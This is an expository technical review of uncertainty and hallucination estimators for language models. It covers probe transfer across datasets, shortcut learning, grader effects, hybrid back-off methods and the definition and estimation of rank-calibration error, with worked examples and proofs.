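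This was also a fairly easy test, because Liu and colleagues graded answers in both datasets with the same word-counting rule. An estimator that had learned the rule's mistakes on CoQA would still have benefited from that on TriviaQA.

Some other changes seem to do little harm. *HACK* (2025) found that probes lost less than 5% when researchers changed the style of prompt used to provoke errors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's text could detect invented names and facts in text from other models. This fits the earlier evidence that many estimators check answers against facts the tool model has learned, regardless of which model wrote the answers.

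### What an estimator may learn instead of correctness

Training rewards an estimator for using anything that predicts how answers are graded, including the topic, the answer's format and the grader's habits. These shortcuts work as long as they also predict the grades on the test questions.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear case in RAGTruth. This dataset contains responses that language models wrote from supplied material, and people have labelled the ones with unsupported statements. Its three tasks are answering questions, writing summaries and turning structured data into prose. LLaMA-2-7B's error rate was 86% on the data-to-prose task, compared with 52% on questions and 46% on summaries.

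The researchers wrote a rule that flags every data-to-prose response and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, about the same as a semantic entropy probe (0.714) and SAPLMA (0.704), although it doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones within any task. An estimator can easily learn this rule because the data-to-prose prompts contain JSON. A linear probe on the model's last layer detected those prompts perfectly.

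Combining the tasks can therefore make a detector look much better than it is. ReDeEP, a detector designed for answers based on retrieved documents, had an AUROC of 0.732 over the whole dataset but only 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on data-to-prose responses. Linear probes from the same study reached 0.64 to 0.69 within each task, so the activations contain some information about errors. This performance didn't carry over to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where the linear probe trained on all of RAGTruth scored 0.514 and no method exceeded 0.56.

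*PARALLAX* (2026) tests for shortcuts in phrasing with a classifier that uses only the text. If this classifier separates right answers from wrong ones as well as a probe does, the probe may be detecting how the benchmark's writers worded their examples. This does not explain every probe result, since on one benchmark where models wrote fresh answers, supervised probes averaged an AUROC of 0.879 across twelve models, while methods trained without labels were near chance.

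### Training on one task and testing on another

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test, reported in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They surveyed earlier work and found that no two papers had used the same combination of new datasets and that 46% lacked a strong unsupervised baseline, which helps explain why published claims about transfer conflict. They then trained more than 2,000 probes under matched conditions, using 1,800 marked answers for each probe in the main experiments.

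Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. The evaluator discards answers in order of uncertainty, tracks the average correctness of those that remain, and takes the area $A$ under the resulting curve:

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{random}}}.$$

A perfect ordering has a PRR of 1 and a random one has a PRR of 0, so a PRR of 0.5 is far better than an AUROC of 0.5, which is what a random ordering gets. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets with short answers (TriviaQA, CoQA and SciQ, which has science questions). Each column shows the results for a different source of training data.

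| Score | Same dataset | Nine other datasets, mixed tasks | One set of medical questions | Three summary datasets | One summary dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| HUQ-SATMD (hybrid) | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
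| Probability of the answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The method in the last row needs no training and ranks answers exactly as negative log-likelihood does. Neither probe beats it on an unfamiliar dataset. The middle-layer probe also did worse when trained on medical questions than when trained on summaries, even though the medical questions belong to the same task as the test, so whether two datasets share a task is evidently a poor guide to how much they differ.

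Small differences in the table mean little, because results vary between training runs. In a reduced version of the test, the middle-layer probe trained on a different task scored 0.30 in the original run but averaged 0.22 over five runs.

Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still work fairly well, so the information about correctness is still present on new data. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the relation between activations and correctness changes from one dataset to another. Hadas Orgad, one of the paper's authors, had found with other colleagues in 2025 that probes rarely beat unsupervised measures on new data. These results could mean that language models have no general signal of truthfulness, only separate signals for different kinds of task, or that a general signal exists but probes trained on one dataset learn an easier shortcut specific to that dataset.

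### Attention patterns and older detectors

Features other than hidden activations may transfer better. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, used attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. If a head gives the tokens weights $p_1, p_2, \dots$ that add up to 1, its spread is

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2.$$

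The spread of a head's attention is 0 when all the weight is on one token and 0.75 when the weight is divided equally among four. It equals the trace of the softmax Jacobian, which measures how easily further training would change the head's attention pattern. The researchers reasoned that training has already settled the patterns used for well-learned facts, so widely spread attention should indicate a higher risk of error.

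They averaged each head's spread over the tokens and trained a logistic regression on the results, using five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. On the training dataset, this probe and a probe on hidden activations both reached an AUROC of 0.87. On other datasets, the attention probe kept 0.74 while the hidden-activation probe fell to 0.62. (The paper's main text gives 0.739 for the transferred hidden-activation probe, which conflicts with its appendix and with the large loss it reports for that probe elsewhere.)

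The comparison is somewhat unfair to hidden activations, because their probe used the last layer, which transferred poorly in Stacey and colleagues' tests. Training the attention probe did not improve its score on new datasets, since averaging the spread over all heads without training gave the same 0.74. How well this average works depends heavily on the model. It scored 0.80 to 0.82 on the three Qwen3 models but only 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B, where ordinary token entropy scored 0.723.

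*Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an even worse result for two older supervised detectors, ITI and MIND. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, their AUROC was between 46% and 58% on four benchmarks covering common misconceptions, school and competition mathematics, and general knowledge. ITI scored 48% on TruthfulQA, even though its probes were trained on questions from that benchmark.

This failure is weak evidence about estimators like Liu and colleagues', because neither detector was trained on marked answers of the kind in the test. ITI was trained on ready-made right and wrong answers, and MIND on labels generated automatically from Wikipedia. Both results do show the risk of training a detector on text the model didn't write and then using it to score the model's own answers. *Circe*'s competing method did better, at 63% to 80%, but Miao and colleagues had tuned its weights on marked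 answers from three of the four benchmarks.

### Hybrid estimators

If a trained estimator is better on familiar questions and the answer's probability is better on unfamiliar ones, a system could use both. Stacey and colleagues' Hybrid Back-Off does this by measuring how unusual each answer is. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $h$ is the answer's activation vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training vectors. Dividing by the covariance makes a given departure count for more in directions where the training data barely vary.

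The method then finds the answer's rank $R$ by distance among the training examples, from near 0 for the most typical to near 1 for the most unusual. It gives the answer's probability a weight of

$$w=\min(1,\;R+0.5)$$

and the trained probe a weight of $1-w$. A very typical answer gets an equal blend. Any answer more unusual than half of the training examples gets no contribution from the probe at all.

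In the table above, Hybrid Back-Off has the best score on familiar data. It exactly matches the answer's probability in the three rightmost columns because it switches the probe off there. This is useful protection, but it doesn't extend the estimator to new tasks. On Gemma-2-9B, Hybrid Back-Off still did slightly worse than the answer's probability after training on nine other datasets (0.61 versus 0.64), so the distance doesn't always detect a shift that harms the probe.

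HUQ-SATMD, an earlier hybrid, also combines the answer's probability with a trained score, but it did worse than chance after training on the medical questions. Hybrid Back-Off converts both scores to ranks within the whole test set, so a live system would need a stored set of answers to rank each new one against. It also fails on long answers, where the probability it falls back on is no better than guessing.

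### How the grader affects transfer

Whether a probe appears to work on long answers can depend on the grader. Stacey and colleagues mostly graded answers with AlignScore, a small model that rates whether an answer is factually consistent with the reference. Under AlignScore, every probe they trained on other data was close to chance on long answers. They then retrained the middle-layer probe on grades from GPT-5 and tested it on PubmedQA, a set of medical research questions. The table gives the PRR under three graders.

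| Training data for the probe | GPT-5 marks | AlignScore marks | ROUGE-L marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubmedQA | 0.69 | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| A different task | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

The questions do not change in the first row, yet the same probe looks very good or worse than random depending on the grader. One reason may be that AlignScore gives low marks to bare "yes" or "no" answers. A probe trained on labels from a grader that accepts such answers would learn something quite different.

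It isn't clear which grader to trust on long text. In a check on 50 pairs of news summaries, one of the researchers chose the better summary in each pair. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, GPT-5's marks agreed with these choices at 0.52 and AlignScore's at 0.32. The intervals were wide and overlapped.

The problem is milder for short answers. On SciQ and TriviaQA, with GPT-5 as the grader, estimators trained on GPT-5's marks had a higher PRR than those trained on AlignScore's. The PRR rose from 0.61 to 0.72 when the training data came from nine other datasets, and from 0.51 to 0.55 when it came from a different task. With AlignScore as the grader, the gains were smaller, at 0.04 and 0.01.

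### Can better training restore transfer?

More varied training data probably helps, though the evidence is mixed. Training on three summary datasets instead of one raised the middle-layer probe's PRR on short questions from 0.32 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.21 to 0.30 for Gemma-2-9B, but these gains may be little more than variation between runs. The mixture of nine datasets did better, but it included other short-answer questions, so similarity to the test may matter more than variety. More data of the same kind helped little in the reduced test on Llama-3.1-8B, where four times as many examples raised the result for a different task from 0.30 to 0.32.

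The choice of layer and tokens matters more when an estimator is tested on a different task from the one it was trained on. Across both models, the middle layer averaged 0.58 and the last layer 0.52 on familiar data, but 0.25 and −0.05 after training on a different task. Averaging the activations over the whole answer worked about as well as using the final token on familiar data (0.58 and 0.57), but much better when the task changed (0.25 and 0.09). Liu and colleagues' estimators use the middle layer but only the final tokens of the question and answer. More elaborate probe architectures made little difference.

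In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) changed the labels to remove shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a small neural network to predict whether the added word was accurate. A right answer followed by "True" and a wrong answer followed by "False" both get the label 1, and the other two combinations get 0. With the four combinations equally common, neither the answer's length nor the added word predicts the label by itself.

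The researchers trained only on TriviaQA, sampling up to 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions. They then tested on two new datasets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. The table shows the AUROC with ordinary right-or-wrong labels, then with the new labels.

| Target model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.769 → 0.759 | 0.654 → 0.745 | 0.541 → 0.653 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.752 → 0.687 | 0.694 → 0.710 | 0.642 → 0.678 |
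| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.615 → 0.732 | 0.607 → 0.678 | 0.585 → 0.573 |

Training on the new labels gave better results in five of the six tests on new datasets, but worse results on TriviaQA itself for two of the three models. We would expect this pattern if ordinary labels had encouraged shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. These results are good evidence that some information about correctness transfers between sets of factual questions, but not that it transfers to other tasks.

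The labels may not explain all of the gains, because the new probes also read activations at the added word, whereas the ordinary ones read the end of the answer. The scheme also doesn't block every shortcut. Suppose long answers are usually wrong. A network can learn to output 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False", and it will then predict the label as well as length predicts correctness. A linear probe can't easily combine two separate signals in this way, so the neural network's lead over linear probes might partly come from such shortcuts. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. However, a shortcut could explain the gains on the new datasets only if it also worked there.

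All three models are small. The main comparisons are between probes and include no score based on token probabilities, so the results can't show whether the new labels restore the advantage that Liu and colleagues' estimators lost. Bhandari and colleagues also cite two studies, by Junteng Liu and colleagues in 2024 and Seonglae Cho and colleagues in 2026, in which training on several datasets together improved transfer. Combining such training with the new labels seems a sensible next step.

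### Checking an estimator trained elsewhere

Before relying on someone else's estimator, a developer should grade a few hundred of the target model's answers to questions from the developer's own application. They should then compare the estimator's AUROC on those answers with that of the probability the model gives its answer, or of semantic entropy if the probabilities are hidden. With 150 right and 150 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to detect a drop towards chance but not a difference of 0.01.

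Evaluators should also make the comparison within each type of question, since a combined score can hide the problem Dubanowska and colleagues found in RAGTruth. People should grade at least some of the answers by the standard that matters in use, because the estimator may have learned an automatic grader's mistakes.

Confidence cut-offs need a separate check. Suppose the target model got 80% of the training questions right, so the estimator gives 0.8 to an answer with no features that suggest it is right or wrong. On harder questions, where the model gets 40% right, such an answer still scores 0.8 but has a 40% chance of being correct. A cut-off of 0.7 could then accept answers that are mostly wrong, even if the estimator ranks answers as well as before. Recalibrating on marked answers to the new questions can correct this.

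If the estimator fails to rank correct answers above wrong ones, the developer can use the same answers to train a new estimator, since about 160 marked questions were enough for Cencerrado and colleagues' method.

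## How rank-calibration is defined and computed

Nearly every comparison so far has used AUROC or ECE. In 2024, Huang and colleagues made three criticisms of these and similar metrics and designed rank-calibration to address all three.

### Three complaints about existing metrics

AUROC and ECE need every answer to be labelled right or wrong, so evaluators have to apply a cut-off to graded scores such as ROUGE. Huang and colleagues' first criticism is that there is no principled way to choose this cut-off.

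They demonstrated the problem with GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to 11,322 TriviaQA questions, scored with ROUGE-L. For the same answers and uncertainty values, negative log-likelihood had the worst AUROC of the measures they compared when the cut-off was below 0.2, and the best when it was above 0.8.

Such a reversal can happen with just three answers. Suppose their correctness scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Measure A orders them 1, 0.1, 0.5 from least to most uncertain, and measure B orders them 0.5, 1, 0.1. If the cut-off is 0.3, the answers scoring 1 and 0.5 are right and the third is wrong. Measure B ranks both right answers ahead of the wrong one (AUROC 1), while measure A ranks only one of them ahead (AUROC 0.5). If the cut-off is 0.8, only the answer scoring 1 is right. Measure A ranks it first (AUROC 1), while measure B ranks it second (AUROC 0.5).

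Researchers still use very different cut-offs. Liu and colleagues used 0.3 and Bhattacharjya and colleagues 0.5, while *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) counts an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.1. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that researchers can improve a favoured method's ranking by choosing a way of marking answers that suits it.

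How much the cut-off matters depends on the correctness score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared automatic marks with human ones on 450 samples, each marked by four people. For the F1 version of ROUGE-L, which penalises both missing and surplus words, agreement with the human marks depended heavily on the cut-off. The cut-off mattered much less for language-model judges, AlignScore, and the version of ROUGE-L that penalises only missing words. The complaint about cut-offs doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, since every answer is either right or wrong.

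The second complaint is that ECE doesn't work for uncertainty measures on scales other than 0 to 1, since subtracting an EigV of 2 from an accuracy makes no sense. A researcher could map the measure to that range, but the ECE would then depend on the formula used. In the Judi Dench example, "London" has a negative log-likelihood $U$ of 1.61. Converting this to a confidence with $e^{-U}$ gives 0.20, while $1/(1+U)$ gives 0.38.

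The third complaint is that some metrics rise with the target model's accuracy even if the uncertainty measure is no better. Huang and colleagues' example is AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. AUARC uses the same curve of average correctness as Stacey and colleagues' prediction-rejection ratio, but does not correct for a random ordering. If every answer has a correctness score of at least 0.9, the AUARC is at least 0.9 for any uncertainty measure, even random numbers.

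Huang and colleagues extend this criticism to AUROC, but it is weaker there because random scores get an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of the model's accuracy. The criticism also largely doesn't apply to the prediction-rejection ratio, because of that metric's correction.

### The expected-correctness curve

Rank-calibration starts from the principle that more uncertain answers should be worse on average. (Huang and colleagues credit a paper on long texts by Caiqi Zhang and colleagues, written at about the same time, with discussing the same principle.) Let $U$ be the uncertainty of a random answer and $A$ its correctness score. The *expected-correctness curve* gives the average correctness at each level of uncertainty:

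$$r(u)=\mathbb{E}[A\mid U=u].$$

The average covers every question in a dataset and every answer the target model might give. The curve therefore depends on the dataset and the model as well as the uncertainty measure.

A measure is *rank-calibrated* if, for every value $u$ that it takes,

$$P(U\le u)=P\big(r(U)\ge r(u)\big).$$

The left side is the share of answers with uncertainty no higher than $u$. The right side is the share of answers whose expected correctness is at least as high as that of answers with uncertainty $u$. An answer at the edge of the most certain 10% should therefore also be at the edge of the 10% with the highest expected correctness.

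This condition holds exactly when the curve falls strictly as uncertainty rises. If the curve falls strictly, then $U\le u$ and $r(U)\ge r(u)$ hold for the same answers, so the two sides are equal. Conversely, suppose the condition holds, and take two levels $u_1<u_2$ with some answers above $u_1$ and no higher than $u_2$. Those answers make the left side larger at $u_2$ than at $u_1$, so the right side must be larger at $u_2$ too. More answers can satisfy $r(U)\ge r(u_2)$ than $r(U)\ge r(u_1)$ only if $r(u_2)<r(u_1)$, so the curve falls from $u_1$ to $u_2$.

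The condition fails if the curve has a flat stretch. At a point inside the stretch, the right side includes every answer on it, because they all have the same expected correctness, while the left side includes only those up to that point.

The *rank-calibration error* is the average gap between the two sides:

$$\text{RCE}=\mathbb{E}_U\Big[\big|P_{U'}\big(r(U')\ge r(U)\big)-P_{U'}(U'\le U)\big|\Big],$$

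where $U'$ is the uncertainty of a second answer, drawn independently of the first. A rank-calibrated measure has an RCE of 0. For a confidence score $C$, the second probability becomes $P(C'\ge C)$, because higher confidence should go with better answers.

If a measure assigns each answer a random number between 0 and 1, expected correctness is the same at every level, so the first probability is always 1. The second is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the gap averages 1/2. The same average is expected for any continuous measure that is independent of correctness.

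### Estimating the error from marked answers

Continuous measures rarely give two answers exactly the same value, so an evaluator can't average the correctness of all the answers at a single level. Huang and colleagues use bins instead:

1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and divide them into $B$ bins of equal size. Their experiments use 20 bins.
2. Calculate the average uncertainty $\bar u_b$ and the average correctness $\bar a_b$ of each bin.
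3. For each bin, find the share of the other bins with average correctness at least as high, and the share with average uncertainty no higher.
4. Take the difference between these two shares, ignoring its sign, and average it over the bins.

In symbols, the *empirical RCE* is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\frac{\#\{b'\ne b:\bar a_{b'}\ge\bar a_b\}}{B-1}-\frac{\#\{b'\ne b:\bar u_{b'}\le\bar u_b\}}{B-1}\right|,$$

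where # means "the number of". The bins are already in order of uncertainty, so the second fraction is just $(b-1)/(B-1)$ unless some bins tie. If the number of answers doesn't divide evenly, some bins have one more answer than others, and the average gives them slightly more weight.

*Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) gives a version of the formula that also compares each bin with itself. This adds $1/(B-1)$ to both fractions, so the result is the same.

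Using too few bins can hide a rise in the curve inside a single bin, while using too many leaves so few answers in each that the averages of neighbouring bins can change order by chance. TriviaQA's 11,322 questions give about 566 answers per bin. If 70% of a bin's answers are right, the standard error of its average is about 0.02, or about 0.04 with a fifth of the data. To show how much the RCE varies, Huang and colleagues resampled each dataset 20 times and reported its mean and standard deviation.

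Chance also affects how to interpret a poor result. A useless continuous measure has a true RCE of 0.5, but in a finite sample its bins will differ in correctness by chance and so rank in a random order. With 20 bins, the estimate will then average about 0.35.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, point out that no estimate of ECE can be reliable without an assumption about the data, such as accuracy changing smoothly with confidence. Estimates of RCE need a similar assumption because the expected-correctness curve, like the accuracy used in ECE, is an average at an exact score.

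Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure called *rankECE*, which sounds like RCE but measures ordinary calibration. It sorts answers by their stated probability of being right, so that neighbours have nearly the same probability. It then multiplies the errors of each pair of neighbours and averages the products:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(z_i-c_i)(z_{i+1}-c_{i+1}),$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th smallest probability and $z_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If answers with stated probabilities near 0.7 are right only half the time, the errors there average −0.2 and the products average 0.04. This avoids bins, but it needs right-or-wrong marks and scores that are already probabilities, so it doesn't help with Huang and colleagues' first two complaints.

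### An example with five bins

Suppose an evaluator sorts a model's answers into five equal bins, from least to most uncertain, and finds average correctness of 0.90, 0.70, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.20. The second and third bins are in the wrong order.

| Bin | Average correctness | Share of other bins at least as correct | Share of other bins no more uncertain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
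| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second bin has two of the four other bins ahead of it on correctness but only one ahead of it on certainty, so it is off by 0.25. The third bin is off by the same amount in the other direction. The RCE is the average over the five bins, 0.50/5 = 0.10.

Bins that are further out of place raise the RCE more. If the second and third bins were in the right order but the first and last were swapped, each of the swapped bins would be off by 1 and the RCE would be 0.40. The RCE depends only on the order of the bins, so the original RCE of 0.10 would not change if the third bin's correctness were 0.89 instead of 0.75.

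In the example, RCE addresses the complaints by using the average correctness scores directly, without a cut-off, and by using only the order of the uncertainty values. Replacing every uncertainty value with its logarithm or multiplying it by 100 therefore doesn't change the RCE.

Suppose a more accurate model produced bins with average correctness of 0.98, 0.94, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.84. The order is the same, so the RCE is still 0.10. The AUARC, approximated by averaging accuracy over the five possible numbers of bins to keep, would rise from 0.75 to 0.95. In practice, bins this close together are more likely to swap order by chance, which can raise the more accurate model's estimated RCE.

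RCE still depends on how the correctness score is built, even though it doesn't use a cut-off. Suppose every answer in one bin scores 0.5, while in another bin 40% score 1 and the rest score 0. The first bin has the higher average, at 0.5 against 0.4. Squaring every score would keep the individual answers in the same order, but it would lower the first bin's average to 0.25 and leave the second's at 0.4. This would reverse the order of the two bins, which could change the RCE.

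### Indication diagrams

Huang and colleagues plot the bins in an *indication diagram* to show where a measure goes wrong, which a single number doesn't reveal. Each bin has a bar whose horizontal position shows the bin's percentile by uncertainty and whose height shows its percentile by average correctness. For a rank-calibrated measure, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right. The RCE corresponds to the total area between the bars and the diagonal.

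In the five-bin example, the second bin should reach 75% but reaches only 50%. Its answers are worse than their low uncertainty suggests, so the measure is too optimistic there. The third bin should reach 50% but reaches 75%, so the measure is too pessimistic there. The other three bars end on the diagonal.

For GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, the diagram for negative log-likelihood stays close to the diagonal (RCE 0.038), while the one for Ecc strays much further (RCE 0.151). The Ecc diagram shows that this is partly because some answers with high Ecc values, which indicate high uncertainty, are good. A developer who saw this might still use low Ecc values to accept answers but not use high ones to reject them.

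The diagram resembles a reliability diagram, but its vertical axis shows percentiles instead of accuracy. It would look the same whether the bins' average answer quality ranged from 0.90 to 0.20 or from 0.98 to 0.84, so judging how good the answers are also requires the averages.

### From rank-calibration to calibration

When answers are simply right or wrong, rank-calibration and ordinary calibration are closely related. Huang and colleagues prove a theorem with two parts:

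- If an uncertainty measure $U$ is rank-calibrated, there is exactly one strictly decreasing function $g$ that turns it into a perfectly calibrated confidence score $g(U)$.
- If a confidence score $C$ is perfectly calibrated, every strictly decreasing function $h$ turns it into a rank-calibrated uncertainty measure $h(C)$.

The function in the first part is the expected-correctness curve itself. The proof takes four steps:

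1. Because $U$ is rank-calibrated, its curve $r$ falls strictly. Different levels of uncertainty therefore have different values of $r$.
2. Define a confidence score $C=r(U)$. The correctness score is always 0 or 1, so its average $r(u)$ is the share of answers at level $u$ that are right, which is a valid probability.
3. Since no two levels share a value of $r$, the answers with confidence $r(u)$ are exactly those with uncertainty $u$. A share $r(u)$ of them are right, so the confidence matches the accuracy and $C$ is calibrated.
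4. Suppose another strictly decreasing function $g$ also gives a calibrated score. The answers with confidence $g(u)$ are again exactly those with uncertainty $u$, and a share $r(u)$ of them are right. Calibration requires $g(u)=r(u)$, so $g$ and $r$ agree at every level that occurs.

For the second part, suppose $C$ is calibrated, so that a share $c$ of the answers with confidence $c$ are right. Applying a strictly decreasing function $h$ gives those answers uncertainty $h(c)$. Higher uncertainty then always means a lower $c$, and so a smaller share of right answers, which makes $h(C)$ rank-calibrated.

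If the second and third bins in the example were in the right order, the function $r$ would assign confidences of 0.90, 0.75, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20. With the bins as they are, a calibrated score that keeps all five bins distinct must give the second bin 0.70 and the third 0.75, which no strictly decreasing function can do.

By the theorem, rank-calibration is a weaker requirement than calibration. A rank-calibrated measure orders answers correctly on average and lacks only the right scale. Finding that scale requires estimating $r$ from marked answers, so a low RCE alone doesn't give a user a probability to act on.

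The proof also works for graded correctness scores if "the share that are right" is replaced with "the average score". The resulting number is then a predicted score, such as an average ROUGE of 0.6, rather than a probability of being right.

### Why RCE and ECE can disagree

The theorem covers only perfect scores, and RCE and ECE can differ widely for imperfect ones. Halving every confidence changes the ECE but not the RCE or AUROC. If a model is right 60% of the time and each answer gets a random confidence between 0.59 and 0.61, the ECE is only 0.005 but the RCE is 0.5.

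Huang and colleagues prove that for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in $(0, 1/2]$, some confidence score has an RCE of $\alpha$ and an ECE of $\beta$. Their proof treats $\alpha=1/2$ separately, but a slightly simpler version of their construction covers every case.

Suppose every answer has the same chance $1/2+\beta$ of being right, whatever its confidence. A share $q$ of the answers have a confidence of exactly 1/2, and the rest have confidences drawn uniformly from the range $1/2-\beta$ to $1/2+\beta$.

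No confidence is above the accuracy of $1/2+\beta$, so the ECE is the accuracy minus the average confidence. The confidences are symmetric around 1/2, so their average is 1/2 and the ECE is $\beta$.

The RCE depends only on ties. All the answers have the same expected correctness, so the first probability in the formula is always 1. The second is the share of answers with confidence at least as high as $C$. The gap between them is therefore the share with lower confidence, and its average is the chance that one random answer has lower confidence than another. If two answers don't tie, each is equally likely to be the lower one. They tie only when both have a confidence of exactly 1/2, which happens with probability $q^2$. This gives

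$$\text{RCE}=P(C'<C)=\frac{1-q^2}{2}.$$

Setting $q=\sqrt{1-2\alpha}$ makes the RCE equal to $\alpha$. For example, a model has an RCE of 0.1 and an ECE of 0.3 if it is right 80% of the time, gives 89.4% of its answers a confidence of 0.5, and spreads its confidence in the rest between 0.2 and 0.8.

The statement leaves out zero because an ECE of exactly 0 means perfect calibration, which by the theorem implies an RCE of 0 as well. An ECE just above 0 does not imply this, as the random confidences between 0.59 and 0.61 show.

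This proves that neither RCE nor ECE can be calculated from the other, but it doesn't show how they relate for useful measures. None of the scores in the construction help tell right answers from wrong ones, and their RCE is low only when many answers have the same score. If every answer has the same score, the RCE is 0. Finding out whether useful measures with a low RCE also tend to have a low ECE would require computing both on real answers.

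### Can isotonic regression lower the error?

Huang and colleagues write that Platt scaling and isotonic regression, two standard ways of recalibrating a score, will not reduce a high RCE, because both are monotone transformations, which leave RCE unchanged. They recommend histogram binning, which can change the order of the scores.

Their argument is correct for strictly monotone transformations. A strictly increasing function of $U$ preserves the order of the answers and any ties between them, so both probabilities in the RCE formula stay the same. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) makes the same point about every metric based on ranking. Platt scaling fits a strictly increasing or decreasing curve, so it can't improve the RCE of a measure that already ranks answers in the right direction.

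Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) explain in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that isotonic regression finds the values that best fit the marks by squared error without reversing the order of the original scores. It is monotone but not strictly so, because it may give neighbouring scores the same value. The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts with the observed correctness at each score. Wherever two neighbours are in the wrong order, it merges them and gives both their joint average, repeating until no violations remain.

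In the five-bin example, the only violation is between the second and third bins. The algorithm merges them at 0.725, so the new confidences are 0.90, 0.725, 0.725, 0.40 and 0.20. Suppose the evaluator keeps the same five bins and recalculates the RCE:

| Bin | Average correctness | New confidence | Share of other bins at least as correct | Share of other bins at least as confident | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
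| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second bin now ties with the third in confidence, so two of the other bins are at least as confident as the second, which matches its rank by correctness. Only the third bin's confidence rank still differs from its correctness rank, and the RCE falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

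That remaining error comes from keeping tied answers in separate bins. Under the exact definition of RCE, all answers with the same score form one group. The merged group has a confidence and an average correctness of 0.725. The groups are then all in the right order, so the RCE is 0.

The same holds in general. For right-or-wrong answers, this follows from Huang and colleagues' theorem, which states that a perfectly calibrated score is also rank-calibrated. Berta and colleagues prove that isotonic regression has zero calibration error on the answers used to fit it, so its exact RCE on those answers must also be zero. On new answers, the RCE won't be exactly zero because the fitted values contain some sampling error.

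Huang and colleagues also conclude from their theorem that a monotone transformation can produce a calibrated score if and only if the measure is rank-calibrated. This too is true only of strictly monotone transformations. If ties are allowed, a monotone transformation can calibrate any measure, even one that ranks answers backwards. For example, if the five bins came in reverse order, isotonic regression would merge them all and give every answer a confidence of 0.59, the overall average. That score is calibrated and has an RCE of 0, but it can't help anyone choose between answers.

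But ties don't always make a score less useful. Berta and colleagues show that isotonic regression either keeps or improves AUROC on the answers used to fit it. Suppose the correctness averages in the example are shares of right answers, and all the answers in a bin have the same score. Merging the second and third bins then raises AUROC from 0.781 to 0.785, because a tie between a right and a wrong answer counts as half correct, and the original order of those bins ranked such pairs wrongly more often than not. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, also note that rank-based measures can improve under transformations that allow ties.

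Merging bins is less accurate than putting them in the right order. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* calls this loss the pooling gap, the average squared distance between the true curve and the best fit that preserves the original order. In the example, merging leaves two of the five bins 0.025 away from their true averages, so the gap is $\tfrac{2}{5}\times 0.025^2=0.00025$. The gap is small because the two bins had nearly the same correctness before merging.

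Histogram binning gives each bin its own average and lets the order change, so there is no pooling gap between bins. Huang and colleagues compute the averages from half of the marked answers and test the result on the other half. Their method lowered the RCE of semantic entropy in every GPT-3.5-turbo test they report. In the example, the second bin gets 0.70 and the third gets 0.75, so the third now counts as more confident than the second, and the RCE is 0 without any ties between bins.

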